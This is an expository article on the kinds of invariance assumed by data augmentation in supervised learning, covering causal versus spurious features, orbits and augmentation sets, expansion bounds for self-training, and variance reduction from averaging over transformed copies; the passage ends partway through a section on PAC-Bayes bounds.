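# Causal invariance and data augmentation as sources of robustness in supervised learning

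## Supervised learning, data augmentation and the meanings of invariance

Supervised learning is machine learning in which a program derives a prediction rule from examples labeled with the right answers. Developers often add data augmentation, training the rule on altered copies of the examples too, such as photographs flipped left to right, and keeping the original labels. They assume that the alteration doesn't change the right answer. Researchers call this an assumption of invariance, but they use the same word for at least three other conditions, and a dataset can meet one condition while violating another.

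### Risk, and estimating it from examples

Consider photographs that each show either a cow or a camel. A photograph is an input, x, and the animal's name is its label, y. A predictor h (also called a hypothesis, model or classifier) is a function that turns any photograph into one of the two names. A loss function ℓ scores the answer against the label, most simply with 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If photographs and labels come from a probability distribution D, the risk of h is its expected loss on D:

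R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

With the simple loss above, the risk is the probability of a mistake. Developers cannot compute it because they do not know D. They can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on their n labelled examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the predictor with the lowest empirical risk from a set of candidates called the hypothesis class. That predictor usually does better on the examples used to select it than on fresh ones. The difference between risk and empirical risk is the generalisation gap. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) set out to bound the expected value of this gap for augmented training.

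A flexible hypothesis class can fit accidents of the sample, so theorists need a measure of flexibility. With two labels, the standard measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the class contains only rules of the form "answer camel if the share of sand-coloured pixels exceeds t", one for each threshold t. A single photograph can be labelled either way, since a low threshold gives "camel" and a high one gives "cow". But if two photographs have shares of 20% and 70%, no threshold labels the first a camel and the second a cow. Every other pair also has a labelling that no threshold produces, so the VC dimension is 1. When the class contains an error-free predictor, the number of examples that ERM needs to push the risk below ε grows roughly as the VC dimension divided by ε.

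All of this assumes that new photographs come from the same distribution as the old ones. When they don't, which is called distribution shift, more examples from the old distribution need not help. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect of such a shift using camera traps, which photograph passing animals from a fixed spot. Their classifier misidentified the species in 19% of images from its training locations and 41% of images from new locations in the same region. Backgrounds cannot explain all of this increase, since lighting and camera type also differ between locations. When the researchers cropped each image to the animal, error still rose from 8% to 20%.

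### Transformed copies with the original labels

A transformation T is a map from inputs to inputs. The examples throughout will be flipping a cow photograph left to right, rotating it, and replacing its background. Pooled augmentation is ERM on the original and transformed photographs together, where the transformed photographs keep the labels of the originals. In practice, the training program usually draws a new random transformation each time it processes an example, which amounts to minimising the loss averaged over transformations. A photograph's augmentation set is the set of inputs that the chosen transformations can produce from it.

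Replacing an image's background is more complicated than flipping or rotating the image, which only rearranges pixels. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) first train a small network on a few hundred hand-marked images to identify which patches of an image belong to the object. A second network fills the hole left by the object. The program then pastes each object onto a randomly drawn background from the same collection. The label stays correct only if the object is cut out well enough to remain recognisable.

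Data augmentation is older than deep learning. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace related ideas to a 1992 program by Baird that generated degraded copies of images. (They also warn that Bayesian statisticians use "data augmentation" for an unrelated technique, adding auxiliary variables to a calculation.) LeCun and colleagues shifted, scaled, squeezed and sheared handwritten digits in 1998, as *Morpho-MNIST* (2018) recounts, and the image classifier AlexNet made augmentation mainstream in deep learning in 2012. The concern that a transformation could make an image's label wrong also appeared early. The digit recogniser in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) trained on digits rotated by up to 15 degrees, but the researchers limited the rotation to 7.5 degrees for 1s and 7s, which look alike.

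### Causes of the label and mere companions of it

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) popularised the example of classifying cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network that labels green images "cow" and beige images "camel" therefore achieves a low empirical risk but fails on a cow on a beach. ERM does not favour the animal's shape over the colour of the ground when both predict the label equally well.

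Explaining what is wrong with the colour rule requires some causal terms. A structural equation describes how a variable gets its value from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one such equation and leaves the others unchanged. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) use the example of an espresso machine to distinguish intervening from observing. A low reading on the pressure gauge is good evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing it to zero does not change the boiler pressure.

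Arjovsky and colleagues give a small system of three equations, in which each noise term is independent of the others:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

Here X₁ is a cause of the label Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. When σ² is 10, the best linear prediction from X₁ alone is X₁, with a mean squared error of 10. The best linear prediction from both variables is about 0.09·X₁ + 0.91·X₂, with an error of 0.91. ERM therefore puts most of the weight on X₂, which is the right choice as long as the system does not change. If an intervention sets X₂ to one million, Y does not change and the error of predicting from X₁ stays at 10, but the rule that uses both variables predicts about 909,000. Milder changes also make that rule's weights suboptimal. If σ² rises to 20, the best weights become 0.05 and 0.95, while the best coefficient for X₁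 alone stays at 1.

Two variables can also be correlated because a third, called a confounder, influences both. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. In the photographs, the confounder is the region. A photographer in the Alps finds cows and grass, and one in the Sahara finds camels and sand, but the grass does not influence the species.

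A causal feature is the function of the input that determines the label. In this example, it is the animal's shape. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without determining it, so the correlation may not hold in other data. Definitions of spurious correlation vary. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious if it is coincidental or due to an external variable. This excludes X₂ above, which is a direct effect of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues propose a broader definition that suits augmentation better. They call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

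### Four conditions under one name

| Name | What stays the same | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Label invariance | The true label of each input | f(T(x)) = f(x), where f gives the true label |
| Invariance of label probabilities | The chance of each label, given the input | P(y given T(x)) = P(y given x) |
| Distributional invariance | How often each input turns up | T(X) has the same distribution as X; a stronger form requires the same of (T(X), Y) and (X, Y) |
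| Causal invariance | The mechanism that produces the label from its causes | The equation for Y keeps its form when other equations change |

A photograph of a cow still shows a cow when rotated by 180 degrees, so label invariance holds. Distributional invariance fails, because people seldom take or publish photographs upside down. *RotBench* (2025), which tests whether models can tell how far an image has been turned, attributes their near-perfect recognition of upright images to mostly upright training data. Theories of augmentation differ in which invariance they assume. Chen and colleagues assume the strong form of distributional invariance, at least approximately, which for rotation means that a bird is about as likely to appear in one orientation as in another. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, need only the labels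 to be invariant. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual framework for counting how many examples a learner needs.) The terminology hides this difference, because Shao and colleagues and Bouyahia and colleagues both write of an "invariant distribution" but define it differently. A collection of upright cows qualifies under the definition of Shao and colleagues but not under that of Bouyahia and colleagues.

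Conversely, a transformation can preserve the distribution of inputs but change their correct labels. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariance Transformations* (2023) defines an invariance transformation as one that leaves the probability of every input unchanged, without reference to labels. In a dataset of road signs where left and right arrows are equally common and exact mirror images of each other, flipping the images preserves their distribution but makes every label wrong. The strong form of distributional invariance rules this out because it applies to the joint distribution of inputs and labels. If the transformation is invertible, the strong form also guarantees that label probabilities are invariant.

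Whether a label is invariant depends on the transformation and the question. A 6 turned upside down is a 9. The benchmark in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) contains 68 pairs of images, including natural pictures and icons, whose interpretation may change after a half turn. In *RotBench*, the task is to identify which way up a photograph is, so rotating a photograph of a cow changes the right answer even though it still shows a cow.

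Label probabilities matter when the input does not determine the label. Shao and colleagues give the example of a blurred image that is equally likely to be a car or a tree, and note that rotating it may change those odds. Suppose that for every 1,000 upright photographs of cars people take one upside down, and for every 1,000 upright photographs of trees they take 50. If cars and trees otherwise blur alike, a photograph that looks like the blurred image turned upside down is 50 times as likely to show a tree as a car. But each rotated copy in an augmented training set keeps the label of its source, so the odds among the copies remain even. A model trained on these copies therefore learns the wrong probabilities for photographs taken upside down, even though every copy is correctly labelled. Shao and colleagues leave open what invariance should mean in such cases, and their theory assumes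 that the input determines the label.

Causal invariance concerns changes to the process behind the data. Kaddour and colleagues state it as the principle of independent mechanisms, under which an intervention on one variable leaves the mechanisms of the others unchanged. If a photographer moves from the Alps to the Mongolian steppe, where camels stand on grass, the mix of images changes, and so do the odds that a blurred brown animal on a green background is a cow, but what makes an animal a camel stays the same. If the people who label the photographs instead decide next year to count bison as cows, the mechanism behind the label changes, even though flipping a picture alters no label in either year. The two conditions coincide for transformations that alter only what does not determine the label, such as the background. Some researchers call these causal invariant transformations.

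### Invariance of the truth and of the model

Each of the four conditions describes the world rather than a trained model. A model is invariant to T if it gives the same answer for x and T(x), but it can be invariant without predicting well. For example, a model that always answers "cow" is invariant to every transformation. Augmentation is meant to give the model an invariance that the true labels have.

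Without such help, the transfer often fails. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted cut-out animals and vehicles onto photographs of sky, sea, buildings and other surroundings. Li used one group of classifiers to find the hardest assignment of eight backgrounds to eight kinds of object, then tested other classifiers on new photographs. Their mean accuracy was 50.3% with a random assignment and 43.7% with the hardest one. Both conditions used the same objects and backgrounds, so the 6.6-point drop comes only from how they were paired. Two pairings, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, account for most of it. Li also excluded classifiers that the pasting itself disturbed.

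Large models that handle both images and text have similar weaknesses. The best of 15 such models in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) correctly answered 37.1% of questions built around spurious correlations. A low score is less surprising because the researchers had collected the questions from another model's errors. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on rotated images corrected the errors that rotation caused in Google's Gemma-3 model.

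The effect of augmentation on robustness depends heavily on the transformation used. Roder and Schweighofer trained classifiers on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land, after removing every training image in which bird and background disagreed. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each classifier handled worst. Plain ERM reached 33%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Heavy generic augmentation, which blended images, pasted patches between them and altered colours, lowered accuracy to 16%. Swapping the backgrounds raised it to about 92%.

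Lacking an invariance does not harm a model's performance if the model never encounters the transformed inputs. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) tested models on upside-down robot camera images and found that the strong models depended heavily on images being upright. It considered this manageable because engineers control how they mount a robot's cameras.

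## How the set of transformed inputs is defined

Researchers define the set of transformed inputs in several ways, and the strength of the label invariance assumption depends on the definition. Under some definitions, the sets for two different photographs overlap. If the label is constant within each set, the two photographs must then have the same label.

### Orbits and augmentation sets

Take the rotations of a square photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. These four transformations form a group, which means that one of them leaves the photograph alone, any two in succession amount to another of the four, and each has an inverse among the four that undoes it. The orbit of a photograph x is everything the group G can turn it into:

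Gx = {g(x) : g in G}

The orbit of a cow photograph contains the cow upright, lying on either side and upside down.

Two orbits are either identical or disjoint. Suppose an image z belongs to the orbits of both x and x′, so that z = g(x) = g′(x′). Then applying g followed by the inverse of g′ turns x into x′. The group contains this composition, so x′ is in the orbit of x and the two orbits are the same. As Shao and colleagues note, orbits therefore partition the input space, whatever the data distribution.

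Many common augmentations do not form a group. Cropping has no inverse, because a crop that keeps the left half of a photograph discards the right half. Rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction have inverses, but two in succession can add up to 60 degrees, which is outside the set. Even unrestricted rotation is only approximately a group on a pixel grid, because a turn of 10 degrees requires interpolating between pixels and cuts off corners.

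For such families, it is natural to use the augmentation set, A(x) = {T(x) : T allowed}. Shao and colleagues extend one of their main results to families like cropping, requiring only that the family include the transformation that changes nothing, so that x belongs to A(x).

The augmentation sets of two inputs can overlap without being identical. For example, photographs of two different cows in similar pastures can both yield a crop of plain grass. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of tight crops of two different cars that show nearly the same tyre. Membership is also not symmetric, since cropping an image of a car can produce an image of its tyre, but cropping the tyre image cannot produce the image of the whole car.

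### Perturbation maps and random kernels

Research on adversarial robustness deals with inputs that someone has altered to cause mistakes. Its basic object is a perturbation map U, which assigns to each input x a set U(x) of altered versions that an attacker may choose from. U(x) is often the set of all images within a small distance of x, so for a cow photograph it includes copies with noise too faint for people to notice.

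As sets, U(x) and A(x) are interchangeable, but the attacker's freedom to choose leads to a different risk. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, contrast an attacker who sees each input before altering it with one who must commit to a single transformation in advance:

Attacker sees the input: E[max over z in U(X) of 1{h(z) ≠ Y}]

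Attacker commits: max over T of E[1{h(T(X)) ≠ Y}]

Here 1{…} is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A classifier might misread half of all photographs when they are tilted left and the other half when they are tilted right. An attacker who sees the photograph can always pick the harmful direction, so the risk is 100%. An attacker who must commit to one direction before seeing the photograph succeeds half the time, so the risk is 50%. Montasser and colleagues study the second risk, which still covers attacks prepared in advance, such as a fixed patch added to every image.

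Neither A(x) nor U(x) records how often each version turns up. A stochastic kernel, written T(x′|x), does, because it gives the probability of producing x′ from x. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, model augmentation this way and allow mixtures, such as flipping half the time and cropping otherwise. If inputs have density P(x), the augmented inputs have density

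P_aug(x′) = ∫ T(x′|x) P(x) dx

A kernel is in effect an augmentation set with weights, and the weights matter when a transformation changes the true label only occasionally. If one random crop in a hundred misses the cow, label invariance on A(x) fails, because it requires every crop to preserve the label. With a kernel, one can instead give the label-change rate ρ, the probability that a random allowed transformation changes the true label, which is 1% here. Zheng and Teng need a separate kernel for Mixup, a method that blends two training examples and their labels, because it produces a new label along with the new input.

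Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, analyse a kernel that multiplies each coordinate of the input by its own random number between 0 and 1. It turns the input (2, 4) into a random point drawn uniformly from a rectangle 2 wide and 4 high. It would dim each pixel of an image by a different amount. They chose this kernel to imitate generic augmentations, which treat causal and spurious features alike.

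### Inputs that share a causal feature

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, start from the label instead of from a list of image operations. They suppose that the label depends on the input only through a causal feature g(x), plus noise, and they allow any transformation that leaves this feature unchanged, so that g(T(x)) = g(x). The set belonging to x is then

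{x′ : g(x′) = g(x)}

If the causal feature is the animal's shape, the set for a cow photograph contains every image with that shape, whether the cow stands on grass, on a beach or in a car park. Any two of these sets are either identical or disjoint, because each input has exactly one value of g. They therefore partition the input space, as the orbits of a group action do, although the definition does not use a group.

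Nobody can write down g for photographs, but Wang and colleagues argue that people often know which transformations leave its value unchanged. For example, the pixels that trace a cow's outline differ from one photograph to the next, but replacing the background does not alter the outline. This approach depends on judging each transformation correctly. Wang and colleagues wrongly write that rotating or flipping a handwritten digit keeps its meaning, which is false for a 6 turned upside down. Their experiment with digits changed only the colours, so this mistake does not affect its result.

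### Labels along chains of overlapping sets

Suppose that the true label f is constant on every augmentation set. If some image z belongs to both A(x) and A(x′), then

f(x) = f(z) = f(x′)

The two centres share a label, even if no allowed transformation turns one into the other. If A(x′) also overlaps A(x″), the label carries over to x″, and so on along a chain of any length. When the transformations form a group, chaining adds no further inputs, because a chain of overlapping orbits never leaves the orbit it started in. With other families, an assumption about one small step can imply that very distant inputs share a label. Wang and colleagues use this deliberately, as when repeated one-degree turns reach every whole-degree rotation. They call a family of transformations a causal essential set if its chains link all inputs with the same causal feature.

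The digits show how this can go wrong. Suppose a developer assumes that turning an image by 30 degrees never changes which digit it shows, so that f(R(x)) = f(x) for every image x, where R is the turn. Take a 6 that reads as a 9 when upside down, and apply the assumption six times:

f(6 upright) = f(6 at 30°) = f(6 at 60°) = f(6 at 90°) = f(6 at 120°) = f(6 at 150°) = f(6 at 180°)

The last image is a 9, so the assumption implies that a 6 is a 9. This happens because the assumption applies to "every image", including a 6 already lying on its side. Rotating that 6 by another 30 degrees brings it closer to an upright 9 than to an upright 6.

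The contradiction disappears if 30-degree turns, in either direction, are assumed harmless only for natural, upright digits. With angles measured from the upright 6, the augmentation set of the 6 runs from −30 to 30 degrees, and that of the 9 from 150 to 210. The sets share no image, so no chain connects them, and the assumption does not cover a 6 at 90 degrees. If people slant their digits by up to s degrees, each set extends s + 30 degrees to either side of its upright digit, so the sets stay separate until s reaches 60.

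Restricting the assumption to natural inputs does not help when the family of transformations is too large. Shao and colleagues also assume invariance only on the orbits of natural data. Any group that contains a 30-degree rotation also contains a 180-degree rotation, so the orbit of an upright 6 includes an upright 9. A dataset with both digits therefore violates their assumption, and a model invariant to the group must misclassify one of them.

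Perturbation maps give a more extreme case, because one can fade a cow photograph into a camel photograph in a thousand steps, each too small to see. If labels were constant on U(x) for every possible image x, all images would therefore have the same label. Here too the assumption makes sense only for natural images, and only if natural images of different classes are more than two perturbations apart.

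### How overlap can correct wrong labels

Chains that stay within a class reduce the number of labels a model needs. If they linked all cow photographs to one another and none to a camel, a model that answered consistently along them would need only one correct label per class. In self-training, an existing classifier (the teacher) assigns labels to unlabelled photographs, and a new classifier (the student) learns from these pseudolabels. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher without any further true labels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) use the idea of such chains to explain this improvement in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*.

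Their augmentation set has some slack. It contains every input within a small distance r of some transformed copy of x, which helps because two real photographs seldom produce crops that match pixel for pixel. The neighbourhood of x consists of the inputs whose augmentation sets overlap its own:

N(x) = {x′ : A(x) and A(x′) overlap}

The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V combines the neighbourhoods of its members. Now let Pᵢ be the distribution of inputs in class i. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a also satisfies

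Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}

If c is 6, for instance, any set that makes up 3% of cow photographs has a neighbourhood that makes up at least 18% of them. The condition rules out a small cluster of odd cow photographs with no links to the rest. A second condition, called separation, keeps chains from crossing between classes by requiring the true label to be constant on A(x) for all but a small share μ of inputs.

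The theorem for self-training requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of each class. It also requires sets up to the size of the teacher's largest error share in any class, written ā, to expand by a factor greater than 3. Let c be the smaller of that factor and 1/ā. The student minimises a weighted sum of two quantities, its disagreement with the pseudolabels and the share of inputs on which its answer varies within A(x). Wei and colleagues prove that

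student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of each class, c is 6 and μ is 0.1%. The student's error is then at most 4% + 0.24%, or 4.24%. As c falls towards 3, the coefficient on the teacher's error rises to 1 and the guaranteed improvement over the teacher disappears.

A counting argument explains where the improvement comes from. Suppose μ is 0 and the student answers consistently within every augmentation set, but repeats the teacher's mistakes on 3% of cow photographs. Each neighbour of such a photograph shares a transformed copy with it, so the student must give both the same wrong answer. By expansion, the student is wrong on at least 18% of cow photographs. The teacher was wrong on 10%, so the student disagrees with a correct pseudolabel on at least 8%. It also disagrees with the teacher on the 7% where it corrected a mistake,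 for a total of at least 15%. The true labels differ from the pseudolabels on only 10%, so they fit better, and the best student cannot retain that many of the teacher's mistakes. The break-even point is 2%, the teacher's error divided by c − 1. By a similar count, the student can be wrong on at most another 2% of cow photographs, all labelled correctly by the teacher, which gives the 4% in the bound.

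With stronger expansion, the pseudolabels become unnecessary. Wei and colleagues consider a classifier that sorts unlabelled inputs into groups as consistently as possible, while keeping every group large enough relative to its inconsistency. If every set of up to half a class expands by a factor c above 1, and the smallest class is large enough relative to μ, the groups match the true classes with an error of at most μ times the larger of c/(c − 1) and 2. For c = 1.5, this bound is 3μ. Without labels, however, there is no way to determine which group is "cow".

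The same reasoning applies to contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar internal features to two altered copies of one photograph and different features to copies of different photographs. *Chaos is a Ladder*, a 2022 paper, attributed the success of contrastive learning to overlap between the altered copies of different photographs in the same class. Zhang and colleagues extended that work with a graph that joins two photographs whenever an altered copy of one is identical to an altered copy of the other. If each class forms a connected graph, training the network to give similar features to copies of the same photograph eventually makes features similar across the whole class. Without any overlap, a network can meet the training objective perfectly while mixing the features of cows and camels at random, and a classifier built on those features may do no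 better than guessing.

Long chains weaken the guarantee because small mismatches add up over the links. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the later classification loss includes a term proportional to Dε, where D measures how many links the graph of a class spans and ε is the largest remaining difference between the features of two copies. Stronger augmentation shortens the chains but eventually links different classes. In a simplified model where augmentation adds random noise to each input, they find that noise weaker than the smallest distance between two examples of a class leaves every example isolated. Once the noise reaches half the distance between the closest class centres, correct labels are no longer guaranteed. Cropping has the same trade-off, because a crop small enough to make all cows look alike may show only sky, which camel photographs also contain.

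### Evidence that real classes expand

Geometry gives some reason to expect expansion. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) uses the example of a ball in d dimensions. Increasing its radius from l to l + 1 multiplies its volume by ((l + 1)/l)ᵈ. For l = 10, the factor is 1.21 in two dimensions and about 13,800 in a hundred. The factor is larger for smaller balls, which helps because the theorem for self-training requires only small sets to expand.

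Expansion, however, is a property of the underlying distribution, not the training set. Wei and colleagues show that a class with a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions, with standard deviation 1/√d in each direction, expands by a factor of 1.5 when A(x) is a ball of radius 1/(2√d). In 10,000 dimensions that radius is 0.005, while two random examples of the class are typically about 1.4 apart. No two training examples would be neighbours, so the chains pass through inputs outside the training set. The student can benefit only if its consistency on the training examples generalises to those inputs. Wei and colleagues give a separate bound for this generalisation.

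To look for these missing links, they used BigGAN, an image generator that can supply inputs between the collected ones. They trained a classifier on generated images of ten kinds of object, and it mislabelled 6.26% of fresh ones. Searching among the images that BigGAN can generate, they found a very similar-looking neighbour that the classifier mislabelled for 20% of the images they started from. The set of mistakes expanded by a factor of about 3.2, just above the required 3. If all its subsets expanded equally within each class and the classes never overlapped, the theorem would limit the student's error to about 5.7%. The student's actual error was 4.31%, and it corrected mistakes more often when they lay closer to a correctly labelled neighbour. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the experiment measured the expansion of only one set, in generated images, whereas the theorem requires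 every small set to expand.

Self-training can also help where the theorem's conditions fail. Wei and colleagues applied a teacher trained on plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, where it was 57.3% accurate. Training on its pseudolabels raised accuracy to 60.7%, and adding a penalty for inconsistent answers raised it to 79.8%. The theorem does not explain this gain, because a teacher with an average error of 42.7% must have been wrong on more than a third of the examples in at least one class. Consistency alone was not enough, since accuracy was only 28.9% for a variant that used no pseudolabels but learned from the original labelled digits and was pushed towards confident, consistent answers on the new ones.

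The gains from self-training vary widely between datasets. Across eight benchmarks with distribution shift, Garg and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on the new distribution from 48.9% to 57.0%. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 38.0% on VisDA, an object-recognition benchmark, but only from 56.5% to 56.8% on satellite images from FMoW. They did not measure expansion, so it is unclear whether the satellite images lack the necessary links or self-training failed for another reason.

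Later work applies expansion to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and surpasses it. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses a bound by Lang and colleagues (2024) that resembles the one above. According to the paper, discarding the weaker model's doubtful labels lowers the error rate among those that remain, but it can also make the remaining examples unlike the discarded ones, which undermines the guarantee for the discarded examples.

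*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) estimated the expansion factor on real microscope images of densely packed cell nuclei in the brain. The resulting bound on the student's error was 0.32, and the observed error was 0.17. The neighbours in this calculation were close in the model's feature space, so the result depends on how the model represents nuclei as well as on the images.

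## The statistical view: averaging over transformed copies reduces variance

Transformed copies can also help when the augmentation sets of different photographs never overlap. If the copies are as typical of the data as the originals, averaging over them reduces the noise that comes from a limited sample. Chen and colleagues base their theory of augmentation on this fact.

### Averaging over an orbit

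Chen and colleagues write X for a whole example, meaning the photograph together with its label. The transformations form a group G, and each one changes the photograph but not the label. Their main assumption, which they call exact invariance, is the strong form of distributional invariance:

gX has the same distribution as X, for every g in G

Now take any function f of an example, such as the loss of a fixed classifier. Its orbit average is

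f̄(x) = E_g[f(gx)]

where g is a uniformly random member of G. For quarter turns, f̄(x) is the mean of the four losses on the four orientations of one photograph.

Suppose we know which orbit an example belongs to, but not which member of the orbit it is. Under exact invariance all four orientations are equally likely, so the expected value of f is its plain average over the orbit:

f̄(x) = E[f(X) given that X is in Gx]

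Since the orbit average is a conditional expectation, two textbook identities apply. The law of total expectation implies that f̄(X) has the same mean as f(X). The law of total variance gives

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)]

The first term on the right measures how much orbits differ from one another, and the second measures how much f varies within an orbit. Replacing f with f̄ removes the second term and leaves the mean unchanged.

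For example, let X be a standard normal variable and let the group contain the identity and the map from x to −x, which leaves the distribution of X unchanged. We want to estimate the mean of X + X², which is 1. The variance of X is 1, that of X² is 2, and the two are uncorrelated, so each sample of X + X² has variance 3. The orbit average of x + x² and −x + x² is x², which has variance 2. With 100 samples, averaging reduces the variance of the estimate from 0.03 to 0.02, the same as using 150 samples without averaging. The reduction is smaller than 200 independent samples would give because X + X² and −X + X² are positively correlated.

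How much averaging helps depends on the quantity being estimated. If the target were the mean of X alone, every orbit average would be 0, so one sample would give the exact answer. If the target were the mean of X², averaging would leave the estimate unchanged.

Training programs usually sample a few random transformations instead of using all of them. With k independent random signs per sample, the variance in the example is 2 + 1/k, which is 3 for one copy and 2.25 for four. Chen and colleagues note that the mean and variance results also hold for transformations without inverses, such as cropping, if they leave the distribution unchanged.

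### From averages to trained models

If f is the loss, pooled augmentation minimises the average of f̄ over the training examples. Suppose a fixed classifier misclassifies one of the four orientations of every photograph, so that its risk is 25%. The loss on a photograph in a single orientation is 0 or 1, but the average over its four orientations is always 25%. If the classifier instead misclassifies all four orientations of a quarter of the photographs and none of the others, the extra copies provide no information about its risk.

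A better risk estimate for each fixed classifier does not guarantee that training will select a better classifier, so Chen and colleagues also study the estimates that training produces. They first take any procedure that estimates a parameter from a dataset and average its estimates over transformed versions of that dataset. The averaged estimate has the same bias as the original and no more variance, so its mean squared error is no higher. This method trains separately on each transformed dataset, whereas pooled augmentation trains once on all the copies together.

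They show that two standard error bounds get no worse for ERM on the pooled copies. One depends on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses of a hypothesis class can match random signs. The other limits the parameter error when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. Lowering an upper bound on the error does not prove that the error itself is lower.

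Their large-sample result compares the errors themselves. With a fixed number of parameters and a growing number n of examples, the estimation error multiplied by √n has a covariance matrix that approaches Σ without augmentation and

Σ_aug = Σ − V⁻¹ E[Cov_g ∇L(θ₀, gX)] V⁻¹

with it. Here θ₀ is the parameter vector with the lowest risk, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and V is the matrix of second derivatives of the risk at θ₀. The subtracted term is the within-orbit variation of the gradient. For maximum likelihood estimation, it vanishes if every model near θ₀ already has the invariance.

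In a simulation, Chen and colleagues estimated the mean of a 100-coordinate normal vector whose distribution stays the same when the order of the coordinates is reversed. Augmentation halved the mean squared error, as one would expect. The first and last coordinates have the same mean, as do the second and second-to-last, and so on, so each mean is measured twice.

They also apply the formula to a small neural network that multiplies a d-dimensional input by a weight matrix, squares the resulting numbers, and halves their sum. The group consists of the circular shifts, which move every coordinate along by the same number of places and wrap those that pass the end back to the start. They derive the matrices that determine the variance with and without augmentation. In simulations with normally distributed inputs, the matrix without augmentation was about d/2 times as large as the one with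 it, or 50 times as large for an input with 100 coordinates.

This ratio is only a rough guide to the benefit of augmentation, because the theory requires the true network to be shift-invariant and the simulation averaged over random weights, which almost never produce such a network. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that practical networks seldom use squares, often have more parameters than examples, and may not reach the best weights in training. To address these limitations, they analyze a wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent with the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Under exact invariance, the complexity term in their error bound is no larger with augmentation than without it, but this again compares only bounds on the error.

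### Estimators that augmentation makes less stable

Exact invariance is neither necessary nor always sufficient for reducing variance. Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022) show in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes* that, for simple averages, it is enough that the transformations do not increase the variance of the data. Lower variance does not guarantee lower error, though. For example, multiplying every observation by zero removes all the variance but usually gives the wrong mean.

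For estimators that are far from linear in the data, pooling the copies can increase the variance even under exact invariance. One example is an estimator that computes an average m from n samples and reports exp(−n·m²), a number between 0 and 1. If m is very noisy, the result is almost always close to 0 and so varies little. If the noise in m is reduced to a moderate level, the results spread out between 0 and 1. In simulations of ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, augmentation made the estimated coefficients less variable but the risk of the fitted model more variable, though not necessarily higher on average. The theorem about averaged estimates still holds, but it does not apply here because the averaging happens before the estimator is computed.

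The effect of augmentation on risk also depends on the number of copies. Huang and colleagues study linear regression without a penalty, where the risk peaks when the number of coefficients is close to the number of examples. Adding five transformed copies of each example lowered this peak but created another where there were five times as many coefficients as original examples. An analysis that assumes unlimited copies does not show this second peak.

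### A PAC-Bayes bound and averaged outputs

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the risk of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data, using its training error and the distance of Q from a distribution P fixed in advance. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when Q and P are equal. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, start from a bound by Catoni for the simple loss that counts mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

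R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−β·R̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − exp(−β))

where R̂(Q) is the average training error, n is the number of examples and β is a positive constant. With 10,000 examples, a training error of 5%, a divergence of 500, δ = 0.05 and β = 1, the bound is about 15%. Halving the divergence lowers it to about 11%.

Catoni's theorem requires independent examples, and four rotations of one photograph are not independent. Lyle and colleagues prove that under exact invariance the bound still holds when R̂(Q) is the average error on the augmented data and n is still the number of original photographs. This bound is no tighter than the ordinary one. They also show that a tighter bound exists, but it is too hard to compute.

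They obtain a better guarantee by averaging the model's outputs instead of its losses:

f°(x) = E_g[f(gx)]

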